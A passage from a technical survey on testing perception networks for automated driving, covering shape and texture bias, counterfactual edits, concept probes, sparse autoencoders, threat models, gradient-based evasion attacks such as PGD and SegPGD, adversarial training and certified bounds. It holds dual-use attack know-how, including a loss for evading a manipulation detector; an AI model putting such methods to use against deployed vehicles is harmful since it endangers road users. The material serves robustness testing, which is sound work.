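The two Mask2Former networks differ by less than three points on normal images but by almost 19 without texture. Heinert and colleagues summarise the results as a shape bias:

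shape bias = (Q_S / s) / (Q_S / s + Q_T / t)

Q_S is the network's score without texture, Q_T is its score without shape, and s and t are the averages of these scores over all tested networks. SegFormer has a shape bias of 0.58 although it scores slightly lower without texture than without shape. A shape bias above 0.5 therefore means that a network depends more on shape than is usual in the group, and adding other networks to the group would change the shape bias values.

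Across the 23 segmentation networks, the score without texture was a better indicator of average robustness to other image corruptions than the ordinary mIoU, with a rank correlation of 0.76 compared with 0.50.

*On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation* (Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues, 2024) examines what a network can learn from each cue. The researchers trained networks from scratch on versions of Cityscapes that contained only some of the cues, then tested them on ordinary images, or on grey images if the networks had been trained on grey.

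| Cues in the training images | CNN, mIoU | Transformer, mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| All | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| All, in grey | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| Shape and colour | 42.2 | 50.5 |
| Texture and colour | 20.1 | 31.9 |
| Outlines only | 13.4 | 11.3 |

The CNN trained on outlines scored very low in this table mostly because its training and test images differed, not because outlines contain too little information. It reached 55.8 when the test images were also converted to outlines. A similar mismatch could account for most of the large drops in the study by Heinert and colleagues, whose networks had never trained on smoothed or shuffled images.

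Mütze and colleagues' results also don't show which cues a normally trained network uses. A network might learn well from outlines alone and still ignore them when texture is available. In their comparison with the CARLA simulator, training on texture and colour gave an mIoU of 56.5 in the simulator instead of 20.1, because the simulator has only a few, very distinctive textures. A network trained in such a simulator could learn to depend on textures that real streets don't have.

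### Counterfactual images

All these tests begin with a feature that someone suspects the network uses, but a counterfactual image can reveal features that nobody suspected. To create one, an algorithm searches for the smallest meaningful change to an image that flips the network's decision. The tester then examines what changed.

Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, do this with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Their method adds some noise to the original image and lets the model remove it again. At each step, it steers the result towards a low value of

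L = λ_c × L_class + λ_p × L_perc + λ_1 × L_1

L_class is low when the network makes the other decision. L_perc is low when the new image looks like the original, and L_1 is low when their pixel values are close. The λ values weight the terms. For driving scenes, the method initially selects the 10% of pixels to which the decision is most sensitive, recalculates this selection at every step, and keeps changes close to the selected areas.

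Guo and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that decides from a BDD100K image whether to drive forward or slow down. The method flipped every decision, in some cases by changing the colour of a traffic light. The traffic-light edits are reassuring because the colour of a light should affect this decision. If the edits had changed a shop sign instead, the tester would have found a possible shortcut.

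A 100% flip rate doesn't prove that the changes are meaningful, because adversarial examples also flip decisions. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) calls such cases false counterfactuals, since they reveal nothing about the concepts a network relies on. According to *LeapFactual* (2025), generative models help to avoid them by keeping the image realistic, but the search usually stops once the network changes its decision, which may be before the correct answer changes. The traffic light in a flipped image might therefore still look red to a person, in which case the tester has found an error.

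Guo and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for what a counterfactual should change. A tester can still treat each one as a hypothesis about which features the network uses. If several counterfactuals alter the brake lights of the car ahead, the tester can switch brake lights on and off in new images with a different editing tool, and compare the effect with that of a control edit. A single counterfactual shows only one way to flip a decision, so it can't rule out that the network uses other features.

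### Edit artefacts and how to control for them

Even a realistic edit can affect a network in ways unrelated to the feature being tested. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) used a generative model to remove objects one at a time from 210 nuScenes scenes and measured how far each removal shifted the path planned by Alpamayo 1, an NVIDIA driving model. On average, removing a bus shifted the path by 0.66 m, a traffic light by 0.48 m, a person by 0.46 m and a car by 0.35 m.

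It is hard to tell how much of this reflects reliance on the objects. The model's planned paths are partly random, and when the team repeated the test with different random seeds, only about 40% of the three most influential objects in each scene stayed in the top three. If individual paths vary with a standard deviation of 1 m and each run averages six of them, the difference between two runs on the same unedited image has a standard deviation of √(2/6), or about 0.58 m, which is larger than most of the reported averages.

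The size of the edit can also affect the result. Panda and colleagues found that the most influential object in a scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, and the second most influential 13,932. Large objects may influence the model more, but removing them also requires the generator to fill in more of the image. The study compared each edited image only with the original, not with a control edit of the same size, so its results can't separate these two effects. The researchers also blanked out all cameras except the front one, which made even the "original" input unusual for the model.

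One comparison partly avoids the problem of object size. Removing a red traffic light shifted the path by 0.76 m and removing a green one shifted it by 0.23 m, although the two are about equally large. This suggests that the model responds to the colour, but the traffic situation also differs, since cars are often stationary at a red light.

The right control depends on which alternative explanation the tester wants to rule out:

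| Alternative explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The output varies randomly | Run the unedited image several times and measure the spread |
| The editing tool leaves traces | Let the tool redraw the object unchanged, or repaint an equally large area nearby |
| The edit changes a second feature | Measure both features before and after, and repeat with a different kind of edit |
| The edited image is unlike the training data | Look for the same effect in real images that lack the feature, or train a copy of the network on edited images |

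None of these is enough by itself. Real images without the feature often differ in other ways, and retraining, as with the deletion test, produces a different network. If an effect appears with two editing tools and in real images, artefacts are an unlikely explanation.

### When context is legitimate evidence

An object's surroundings can be legitimate evidence, like the ski poles in the D-RISE maps. In Shetty and colleagues' experiments, removing a plant changed the segmentation of its pot in half of the images, often to "trash can". They consider this harmless because a pot without a plant looks like a trash can. In traffic, a zebra crossing is a good reason to expect pedestrians, and a small blurred shape above a bicycle is probably a rider.

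Relying on context becomes a problem when context influences the output more than the object does. Shetty and colleagues tested for this in classifiers of everyday photographs. An image that contains the object but lacks something that usually appears with it should score higher for that object than an image without the object. Their classifier violated this rule in 34% of cases. For computer mice, it did so in more than 90%, despite an average precision of 0.88.

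The same rule works for pedestrians and zebra crossings. The tester removes the crossing from one copy of the image and the pedestrian from another. Suppose the detector reports a pedestrian when its confidence is at least 0.5, and its confidence in the original image is 0.9. If the confidence is 0.7 without the crossing and 0.1 at the same spot without the pedestrian, the crossing helps detection but isn't necessary for it. If the values are 0.4 and 0.6, the detector misses a person who crosses elsewhere and reports one on an empty crossing.

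## Checking whether the network represents the right concepts

Image edits can show that a detector misses a pedestrian whose legs have been removed, but not whether the network represented them as legs. To check this, testers look for concepts in the network's activations, the numbers each layer computes for an image. A concept is a property that humans can name, such as "head" or "leg".

The statement "the detector knows what a leg is" can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence:

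| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Legs can be read out of the activations | A small classifier finds them in new images, and does much worse on an untrained copy of the network | Whether the detector's output depends on them |
| The detector uses legs | Removing the leg information lowers recall more than removing random information | Whether other concepts were removed along with it |
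| The detector uses nothing but the named concepts | Its output stays the same when everything else is removed from the layer | Whether the named concepts carry hidden extra information |

### Fitting a concept probe

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect images that show the concept and images that don't.
2. Run the network on them and record the activations of one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier, called a probe, that separates the two groups. Its weights form a vector v, the concept activation vector, which points from "no leg" towards "leg".
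4. Score the probe on held-out images from other recordings.
5. Measure how the network's output changes when the activations move slightly along v.

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) gives the typical accuracy of such probes as 80 to 95%. The images without the concept matter as much as those with it. If all the images with legs are street scenes and the others are landscapes, the probe may learn to recognise streets rather than legs. In an experiment on skin images, probes for medical concepts reached only 50 to 65% accuracy when the negative examples were random images, and 60 to 75% when experts had labelled them as lacking the concept.

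The fifth step comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which calls it testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). For each image x of a class, the tester computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations and multiplies it by the concept direction:

S(x) = gradient(x) · v

TCAV score = images with S(x) > 0 / all images of the class

Suppose a layer has only two activations, the leg direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for one pedestrian is (2, −1). Then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so moving the activations slightly in the leg direction would raise the pedestrian score. If S is positive for 160 of 200 pedestrians, the TCAV score is 0.8. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image gets a perfect score. A report should also give the average size of S.

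A single high score is weak evidence, because if the gradients of all pedestrian images point roughly the same way, even a random direction gets a score near 0 or 1. The tester therefore refits the probe many times with different negative examples and uses a t-test to check whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5. The tester also compares the scores with those of directions fitted to random groups of images.

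For a detector, the tester also has to choose which predicted box to compute the gradient from. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, start from the class score of one box. If the detector missed the pedestrian, they use the raw box that best overlaps the person, before post-processing discards it.

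### Concepts that appear together

A network can get a high TCAV score for a concept it doesn't need. Nicolson and colleagues generated images of simple shapes so that they could control what defines each class. In one version, only triangles can be red. A network trained on these images had a high TCAV score for "red" when recognising striped triangles, although colour is irrelevant to that class. It classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues consider it unlikely that the network uses red. This result shows only that the network doesn't need red, which could still raise its output for the class. Because only triangles can be red, the direction for "red" probably also represented part of "triangle".

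Heads and torsos nearly always appear together, so the direction found for "head" may partly represent torsos. Testers can compare the directions of related concepts and include images that show one concept without the other, such as a head visible above a parked car.

Removing a concept is a more direct test of use than the gradient. With v scaled to length 1, the tester replaces the activations a by

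a′ = a − (a · v) × v

and runs the rest of the network. Suppose recall falls from 90% to 70% without the head direction, and to 88% when the tester removes equally large components along random directions. The head direction then accounts for about 18 points, though some of them may belong to the torso.

### Body parts and logical rules

Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, looked for five body parts in two detectors, Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1. Instead of a classifier, they attached a small segmenter to one layer, which estimates for every position how likely it is to show the body part. The detectors themselves stayed unchanged. The images came from COCO. These are the IoU values at the best threshold:

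| Body part | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Arm | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Leg | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Ankle | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Wrist | 0.18 | 0.15 |

An IoU of 0.33 means two equally large regions share half their area, so the body parts can be read out of the network, but only roughly. Part of the error probably comes from the labels, which Schwalbe and colleagues derived from marked points on the body instead of outlines.

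They then used the segmenters to check a rule: heads and limbs belong to a person. Schwalbe's overview for Continental gives the simplest form, "a head implies a person". At each pixel, a is the confidence that it shows a body part and b is the detector's confidence that it belongs to a person. In one version of the rule, the alarm value is

alarm = a × (1 − b)

If a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the alarm is 0.72, which suggests that the detector has missed someone. The check needs no labels once the segmenters exist, so it can also run in the vehicle.

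Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that a single rule uncovers a substantial proportion of detection errors, but the image-level results are weaker than this suggests. For EfficientDet, the monitor can find at least 98% of the faulty images with a precision of at least 60%. However, the published scores imply that roughly 58% of the images were faulty by the study's definition, so flagging every image would do almost as well. The stricter setting is more useful because at least 95% of its alarms are correct, although it may find only about a tenth of the faulty images. For Mask R-CNN, a faulty image gets a higher alarm value than a faultless one in only 63% of random pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

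The average truth value of the rule is a poor summary because most pixels contain no body part and therefore satisfy the rule automatically. The average is 0.99 for Mask R-CNN and 0.98 for EfficientDet.

The worst violations were more informative. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden, and Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small around people whom an obstacle split into separate parts. In each correct alarm, a body part could be read from the network, but the detector still reported no person, so a detector does not always use the information that can be read from its network.

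### How stable concept directions are

A direction is poor evidence if it changes each time it is fitted. Mikriukov and colleagues fitted directions for "head", "torso" and "legs" 15 times in each of ten layers of three detectors. They measured stability by multiplying the probe's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) by the average cosine similarity between the 15 directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical.

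| Detector | Earliest tested layer | Best layer | Best layer, separate weights for each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| SSD | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

The first two columns of scores use directions with one weight per feature map, after averaging over the image. The last column uses directions with a weight for every position in every feature map, and 80 training examples are too few to determine that many weights reliably. In YOLOv5s's sixth layer, the cosine similarity is 0.96 (an angle of about 17°) for the simpler directions and 0.62 (about 52°) for the others. Mikriukov and colleagues recommend the simpler directions and at least 40 to 60 examples per concept.

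These results show good repeatability, but the concept images were cut-out body parts on random noise, so a tester still has to score the probes on real street scenes. All 15 runs also used the same trained network. Retraining changes the order and meaning of the feature maps, so the angle between an old and a new concept direction is meaningless. The tester has to refit the probes and compare their held-out scores and effects on the output.

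The choice of layer can reverse the conclusion. In the shape images of Nicolson and colleagues, the concept "cross" appeared to raise the score for solid red squares in one layer and lower it in the next, although probes for shapes had more than 93% accuracy in every layer. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the others for 14% of the tested combinations of concept and class. Testers should therefore choose several layers before seeing the scores and report the results for each.

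### Detectors built on concepts

Developers can build concepts into a network instead of searching for them after training. A prototype-based network compares image regions with learned vectors that stand for typical examples and bases its decision on the similarities. *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (Feifel, 2025) presents a pedestrian detector of this kind, and then one that uses vectors for body parts. Training the second detector groups the activations of each body part together and pushes those of different parts apart. An engineer can then see which body-part vectors a detected pedestrian resembled.

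Such constraints could reduce accuracy. To make the comparison fair, Feifel builds the ordinary and the interpretable detectors on the same generic design. He describes the interpretable detectors' performance as "state-of-the-art" in the dissertation's English abstract but, more modestly, as competitive in the German one. If either description is right, developers don't have to give up much accuracy. The concept-based detector also adapted to real scenes after training on labelled synthetic images and unlabelled real ones.

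This design makes it easier to show that the detector uses the concepts, because they are part of the decision, but it doesn't guarantee that the concepts mean what their labels suggest. A vector called "leg" might also respond to a signpost. Concept bottleneck models pass every decision through named concepts, and Nicolson and colleagues cite research in which some of these models predicted a concept from image regions far from the object. Interpretable detectors therefore need to be tested with the same image edits and planted shortcuts as ordinary ones.

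### Sparse autoencoders in driving networks

Probes find only concepts that someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder learns features from the activations without labels. It approximates each activation vector x as

x ≈ D × z

where each column of D is a direction and z contains the strength of each feature. Training keeps most entries of z at zero, so that a few features describe each input. People then name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the results as hypotheses, which testers have to check in controlled experiments.

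Three studies from 2026 apply the method to driving. All three examine networks that also plan the vehicle's path, so their results may not carry over to a pure perception network.

*Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well single features locate objects in three networks that predict how a scene will develop. The average F1 score over cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights was 0.24 with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 0.35 with the paper's method, which groups related directions and links neighbouring parts of the image. With the paper's method, roads scored 0.67, which leaves an average of about 0.24 for the other three classes. Single features therefore locate most objects poorly, although combinations of features may do better.

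Tao and colleagues also changed features in two selected scenes where one of the networks had planned a path that ended in a collision. Strengthening a feature for the rear of cars avoided one collision, and removing a road feature avoided the other. But the changes were 10.3 and 2.5 times as large as the original activations, so they show that the features can influence the path but provide little evidence of how the network uses them in normal operation.

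In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) tested whether a feature's response to something in the image predicts its effect on driving. They edited camera images, for example by turning a green light red or adding a pedestrian, and recorded which features changed. They then strengthened each of these features and measured the effect on braking. The direction of the effect matched the feature's response to the edit in 61% of cases, where guessing would give about 50%. The correlation was 0.172, so a feature's response explains only about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. Gagvani and colleagues call the alignment consistently positive but moderate. A tester therefore can't assume that a feature that responds to pedestrians makes the car brake for them.

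In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) switched off three features that appeared to harm the driving model GTRS. Its driving score, which combines collisions, lane keeping, progress and other criteria, rose from 0.496 to 0.593. Progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so the car drove more cautiously. They don't report what happens when three random features are switched off, which might also make the car more cautious. The choice of autoencoder also affects the score. The original model scored 0.524, and inserting a larger autoencoder with all features active raised that to 0.552, so part of the gain over the original may not come from switching off the three features.

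They also found that in GTRS, features for a car ahead influence the score for obeying traffic lights, probably because cars often stop in front of red lights. This is evidence that the model does not judge traffic lights only by the lights themselves. In a second model, iPad, removing the rear camera image changed no features, and the output had no measurable gradient with respect to that image. Showing that a network ignores one input is much easier than showing that it uses nothing beyond a list of concepts, because the tester can remove the input completely and knows exactly what was removed.

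## Choosing the attacker and computing worst-case inputs

A detector that relies on the right features in ordinary images can still fail when someone alters an image on purpose. How easily it fails depends on the attacker. Someone with a printer and a ladder has fewer options than someone who holds a copy of the network's weights. Before running any attack, testers therefore write a threat model, which has four parts:

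- Goal: An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, and a targeted attack only with a chosen one, such as a stop sign that the network reads as a speed limit. For a detector, the goal also states whether the attacker hides real objects or creates false ones.
- Knowledge: A white-box attacker knows the architecture and weights. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs, and either sends many queries or attacks a substitute network in the hope that the same image also fools the real one.
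- Access: Physical access covers objects near the road and the outside of the sensors. Remote access covers signals and messages, and privileged access covers stored data, software and weights.
- Limits: These include the perturbation budget, the size of a sticker and the number of queries.

Suppose the attacker wants a detector to miss pedestrians at one crossing, has a leaked copy of its weights, and can put up a single poster of one square metre. Faint noise across the whole camera image is then not a valid attack, however much it degrades detection, because this attacker cannot add it.

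Testers often assume a white-box attacker even if the weights are secret. Early studies found that altered images rarely fooled a second segmentation network, but later work showed how to make them transfer, as Gu, Zhao and colleagues point out in *SegPGD* (2022).

### Where attacks enter the pipeline

Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, sort attacks by whether they target the data, the network or the input. The table follows their survey, with sensor spoofing on a separate line:

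| Point of attack | Attack | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Poisoning: adding, deleting or relabelling examples | Access to data collection or storage |
| Stored network | Changing the weights | Privileged access to software or training |
| Network outputs | Model theft: training a copy on the answers to many queries | Repeated queries |
| Scene | Evasion: altering what the camera sees | A line of sight |
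| Sensor | Spoofing: sending false laser or radio signals | A calibrated laser or a radio transmitter |
| Link from sensor to network | Man-in-the-middle: changing data on the way | Access to the connection |

An attacker who steals a copy of a network through queries can compute white-box attacks on the copy and use the results against the original.

A threat analysis decides which entries to test first. In their April 2026 risk assessment, Pavlitska and colleagues rated nine threat scenarios for a camera-based network, including these six:

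| Scenario | Feasibility | Risk | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training images | High | High | Monitor dataset integrity |
| Sticker on a vehicle | Medium | High | Adversarial training, physical robustness |
| Crafted object in the scene | Medium | High | Robust training, detection |
| Rapid scene changes, such as flickering lights, that slow perception | Medium | Medium | Faster network, better scheduling |
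| Object of implausible shape | Low | Medium | Plausibility checks |
| Delayed outputs | Low | Low | Accept and monitor |

The ranking puts stickers before flickering lights, but it does not order the most serious scenarios, because five of the nine are rated "high".

The high feasibility rating for poisoning is also debatable, since Gupta and Passerone write that poisoning generally requires privileged access to a data or model pipeline. Feasibility depends on the data source, because poisoning is harder when a carmaker trains only on recordings from its own test vehicles than when it collects images from the web.

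The nine scenarios do not include model theft. A carmaker could add it and rate its impact by the attacks that a stolen copy would allow.

### Evasion as an optimisation problem

For an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the network's weights alone and changes the image to raise the loss that training had lowered. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, write this as a constrained maximisation:

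δ* = argmax L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the image, y the correct label, f the network, L the loss and δ the change to each colour value. The constraint limits the largest single change, called the ℓ∞ norm of δ. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the usual budget of 8 brightness levels is ε = 8/255. Attackers can instead search for the smallest change that causes a given amount of damage, such as wrong labels on 99% of the pixels.

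Such small changes can have a large effect because an image has so many values. Take a linear score with 100,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.001 or −0.001. The attacker moves every input by 8/255 in whichever direction lowers the score. Each move shifts the score by only 0.00003, but together they shift it by

100,000 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 3.1

If the score is the log-odds of "pedestrian", this is enough to reduce confidence from 88% to 24%. Random noise that moves every input by the same amount, randomly up or down, mostly cancels out and typically shifts the score by about 0.01, so testing with random noise cannot replace an attack test.

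Over a small enough range, the gradient gives a good linear approximation of a deep network, so the attacker can use it to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel's value.

### PGD step by step

Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows the gradient in many small steps:

1. Add random noise of at most ε to the image.
2. Run the network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
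3. Move every value by a step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Reset any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the edge of that range, and any value outside the valid range to its limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of iterations.

As a formula:

x_{t+1} = clip(x_t + α × sign(∇L))

With α = 0.01, each step moves a pixel by about 2.5 brightness levels. A pixel that starts at 100 and moves up each time reaches 107.6 after three steps. A fourth step would take it to 110.2, so the algorithm resets it to 108. For a targeted attack, y is the label the attacker wants, and the algorithm subtracts the step instead of adding it. Two older attacks are simpler versions of PGD. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, and the basic iterative method (BIM) takes many but starts from the unchanged image.

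### What SegPGD and CosPGD change

In segmentation, the loss is an average over all pixels. Once PGD has made the network classify a road pixel as "pavement", raising the loss there adds no further error. But misclassified pixels have the largest losses, so they dominate the gradient, and the attack makes slow progress on the pixels that are still correct.

Gu and colleagues split the loss into two parts:

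L = (1 − λ) × loss of correct pixels + λ × loss of wrong pixels

with λ = (t − 1)/(2T) at step t of T. In the first of 20 steps, λ is 0 and only correct pixels count. In the last step, λ is 0.475 and both groups count almost equally. Keeping λ at 0 throughout works less well because some pixels become correct again once the attack ignores them.

*CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) replaces this either-or weight with a gradual one. It multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the predicted class probabilities and the correct label. For a road pixel with predicted probabilities of 0.8 for road, 0.1 for pavement and 0.1 for car, the weight is 0.98. It falls to 0.27 if the attack changes these probabilities to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The method also works for tasks such as motion estimation, where a pixel's output is not simply right or wrong.

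Both changes make the attack more efficient. After ten steps on an ordinary PSPNet, a segmentation network, mIoU falls to 4.14 with BIM, 1.88 with SegPGD and 0.13 with CosPGD.

### A benchmark of 137 networks

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) reports 6,139 evaluations of 76 segmentation networks and 61 object detectors under attacks and synthetic corruptions. It uses two worst-case scores:

- The reliability measure is a network's lowest mIoU or mAP under any of the attacks. Segmentation networks face PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD, and detectors face BIM and PGD, with 20 steps each.
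- The generalization ability measure is the lowest score under any corruption at severity 3 of 5.

At a budget of 8/255, almost all segmentation networks fail completely. They perform slightly better under the benchmark's ℓ2 budget, which limits the square root of the summed squared changes, possibly because this attack is much weaker. In a colour image of 512 × 512 pixels, changing every value by 8 levels gives an ℓ2 norm of about 7,100, whereas the benchmark allows 64 (if it uses the same 255-level scale).

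For segmentation networks, the paper finds a positive but not strong correlation between resistance to attacks and resistance to corruptions, and only for ℓ2 attacks. For detectors, it finds none. These results are weak evidence about whether the two properties are related, because measuring a correlation requires scores that differ. Under the ℓ∞ attack, nearly all segmentation networks score close to zero. Most detectors also have a very low worst-case corruption score, because a few types of simulated motion blur and fog make them fail almost completely. Smaller attack budgets, such as 1/255, and average corruption scores would leave more differences to compare. Without such tests, a tester should not use either score to predict the other.

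The detector results come from generic attacks, which may miss weaknesses specific to detectors. Such attacks can also cause a different kind of error from the one in the threat model. In one published example, PGD makes a detector report objects that do not exist, while blur and fog make it miss real ones. To model an attacker who wants to hide pedestrians, the tester should maximise the loss on the pedestrians' boxes instead of the overall loss.

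### How a weak attack makes a network look strong

An attack result is only as good as the search behind it, and the simplest mistake is to stop too early. Gu and colleagues attacked PSPNet on Cityscapes after adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. The table shows the mIoU after different numbers of PGD steps:

| Attack used in training | Clean | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
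|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.98 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| PGD, 3 steps | 71.28 | 28.79 | 17.3 | 9.29 | 3.95 |
| SegPGD, 3 steps | 71.01 | 33.52 | 25.23 | 19.22 | 13.04 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 69.85 | 26.00 | 24.75 | 23.86 | 22.8 |

The second network scores seven times as high after 10 attack steps as it does after 100. After 20 steps, the network trained with SegPGD is slightly ahead of the one trained with seven-step PGD, but after 100 steps it is almost 10 points behind. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* treats 20 steps as enough, especially for relative comparisons, but stopping at 20 here would have favoured the wrong network.

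A network's gradients can also give the attack no useful direction, which researchers call gradient masking. For example, if a pre-processing step rounds all pixel values, the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD can't use it to find harmful images. These images still exist, and an attacker may find them by querying the network or attacking a substitute.

According to the benchmark paper, Mask2Former is harder to attack than the other segmentation networks, but not more robust. It at first appeared slightly more robust, but it had been tested only with plain PGD, because its design does not provide the per-pixel loss that SegPGD and CosPGD need. With 40 attack steps, even a budget of 2/255 reduced its mIoU to 0.35%, compared with 3.8% for SegFormer.

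Another mistake is to leave the defence out of the attack. Some systems run a separate detector that raises an alarm when an image looks manipulated. An attack computed only against the perception network may trigger the alarm every time, but an attacker who knows about it would maximise

L_total = L_network − c × alarm

where c sets how much avoiding the alarm matters. Halmosi and colleagues make the same point about defences that compare the outputs of several tasks or networks, since one altered image can mislead them all. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

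Different networks are also vulnerable to different attacks. Halmosi and colleagues ran ten attacks on 22 adversarially trained segmentation networks and kept the most damaging result for each image. On Cityscapes, one attack lowered the per-image mIoU of a DeepLabv3 network only from 49.6 to 45.3, while another lowered it to 0.6. The mIoU of every network trained on equal parts attacked and clean images fell to almost zero.

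Taking the worst attack for each image is stricter than the benchmark's method, which takes the single attack with the lowest average score. If one attack makes the network fail only on the first of two images and another only on the second, each attack's average is moderate, but an attacker who picks the attack for each image can make the network fail on both.

Several checks can reveal a weak attack:

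| Check | Sound attack | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the budget | The score falls to about zero | A larger budget does not lower the score |
| Add steps and random starts | The score levels off | The score is still falling at the end |
| Compare one step with many | Many steps do more damage | One step does more |
| Compare attacked and clean images | The score is lower on attacked images | It is higher on attacked images |
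| Transfer images from another network | They do less damage than the white-box attack | They do more |
| Try random changes within the budget | They rarely succeed where the attack failed | They often do |

The first check works because an attacker with an unlimited budget can turn every image plain grey, and no network can recognise a sign in a plain grey image. The 21% accuracy that remained in the traffic sign audit is therefore suspicious. The audit's budget of 0.3 is so large that a sound attack should have left an unprotected classifier with almost no accuracy. The search may have been too short, or the pixel scale may have been different.

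Passing all six checks doesn't prove that the attack found the worst image. It only rules out the common mistakes.

### Adversarial training and what it costs

Adversarial training turns the attack into a training method. In each step, the developer attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images:

minimise over the weights: average of [ max L(f(x + δ), y), with |δ_i| ≤ ε ]

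Computing the attacks makes training an image classifier 3 to 30 times slower, according to figures Gu and colleagues cite. The problem is worse for segmentation because effective attacks need more steps.

The larger cost is accuracy on clean images. Halmosi and colleagues measured these pooled mIoU values for PSPNet on half-resolution Cityscapes images:

| Training | Clean | Under ten attacks |
|---|---|---|
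| Ordinary | 66.3 | 0.0 |
| Half of the images attacked with SegPGD | 59.7 | 0.0 |
| All images attacked with SegPGD | 31.2 | 20.3 |

The last network keeps two thirds of its score under attack, but on clean images it scores less than half as high as the ordinary network. A carmaker could hardly accept that, since the vehicle processes clean images all day and may never face an attack.

Some networks seem to gain robustness with little loss of clean accuracy. In the same study, one group of networks started from an adversarially trained backbone. On everyday photographs, a network from this group has a clean pooled mIoU of 72.1, compared with 72.5 after ordinary training, and keeps 32.8 under attack. But when the IoU under attack is averaged image by image, it is only 13.2. Halmosi and colleagues suspect that such networks favor large objects over small ones. In their examples, the attacks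 delete small birds completely, while a large bird partly survives. In a street scene, the small objects would include distant pedestrians. The adversarially trained Cityscapes networks did not show this bias. Because it varies between networks, testers should report both averages.

Image classifiers usually lose less accuracy on clean images from adversarial training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, the adversarially trained networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same architecture. The largest loss was 20.5 points, and one adversarially trained network was 0.4 points more accurate. The ordinary networks were trained with older recipes, so the gap to a well-trained modern network may be larger.

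Better training methods can reduce the loss in clean performance. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) studies networks that identify where a photograph was taken. Plain adversarial training lowered the clean recall of two such networks by 9.5 and 6.9 points after three epochs (passes through the training data), while the paper's method lowered it by 2.2 and 1.4 points. The method's best versions reached 47.3% and 55.3% recall under attack while losing less than 5 points of clean recall. Plain adversarial training eventually reached slightly higher recall under attack, but lost about three times as much clean recall. It is unclear whether this would carry over to segmentation, where a network has to label every pixel correctly.

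Adversarial training adds no delay in the vehicle, but it mainly protects against the kind of attack used in training. *AdROD* (2026), a study of robust object detection for driving, reports that this training fails to generalise to unseen threats. In that study, an ensemble of detectors running continuously was more robust but processed only 5.4 frames per second on a vehicle-class computer, so a car at 50 km/h would travel 2.6 m between frames.

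Adversarial training can also reduce privacy. Gupta and Passerone cite research in which adversarially trained networks revealed more about which images were in their training data.

### Provable bounds

A proof can show that no attack within a given budget succeeds, which an attack test cannot do. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai et al., 2024) describes adversarial tests as giving an upper bound on robustness and formal verification as giving a lower bound. If the best attack leaves an accuracy of 55% and a proof covers 30% of the images, the true worst-case accuracy lies between 30% and 55%. Both figures must refer to the same network and budget.

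Formal verification calculates the range of outputs that all allowed inputs could produce. For the linear score above, a starting value of 2 gives a range from −1.1 to 5.1, which includes negative values, so the "pedestrian" classification is not guaranteed. In a deep network, the calculated range usually overestimates the true range more with each layer, and for large networks it is often too wide to prove anything.

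Randomised smoothing avoids this by changing how the network makes its decision. The system adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and outputs the most common class. If p is the probability of that class and is greater than 1/2, no change with an ℓ2 norm below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

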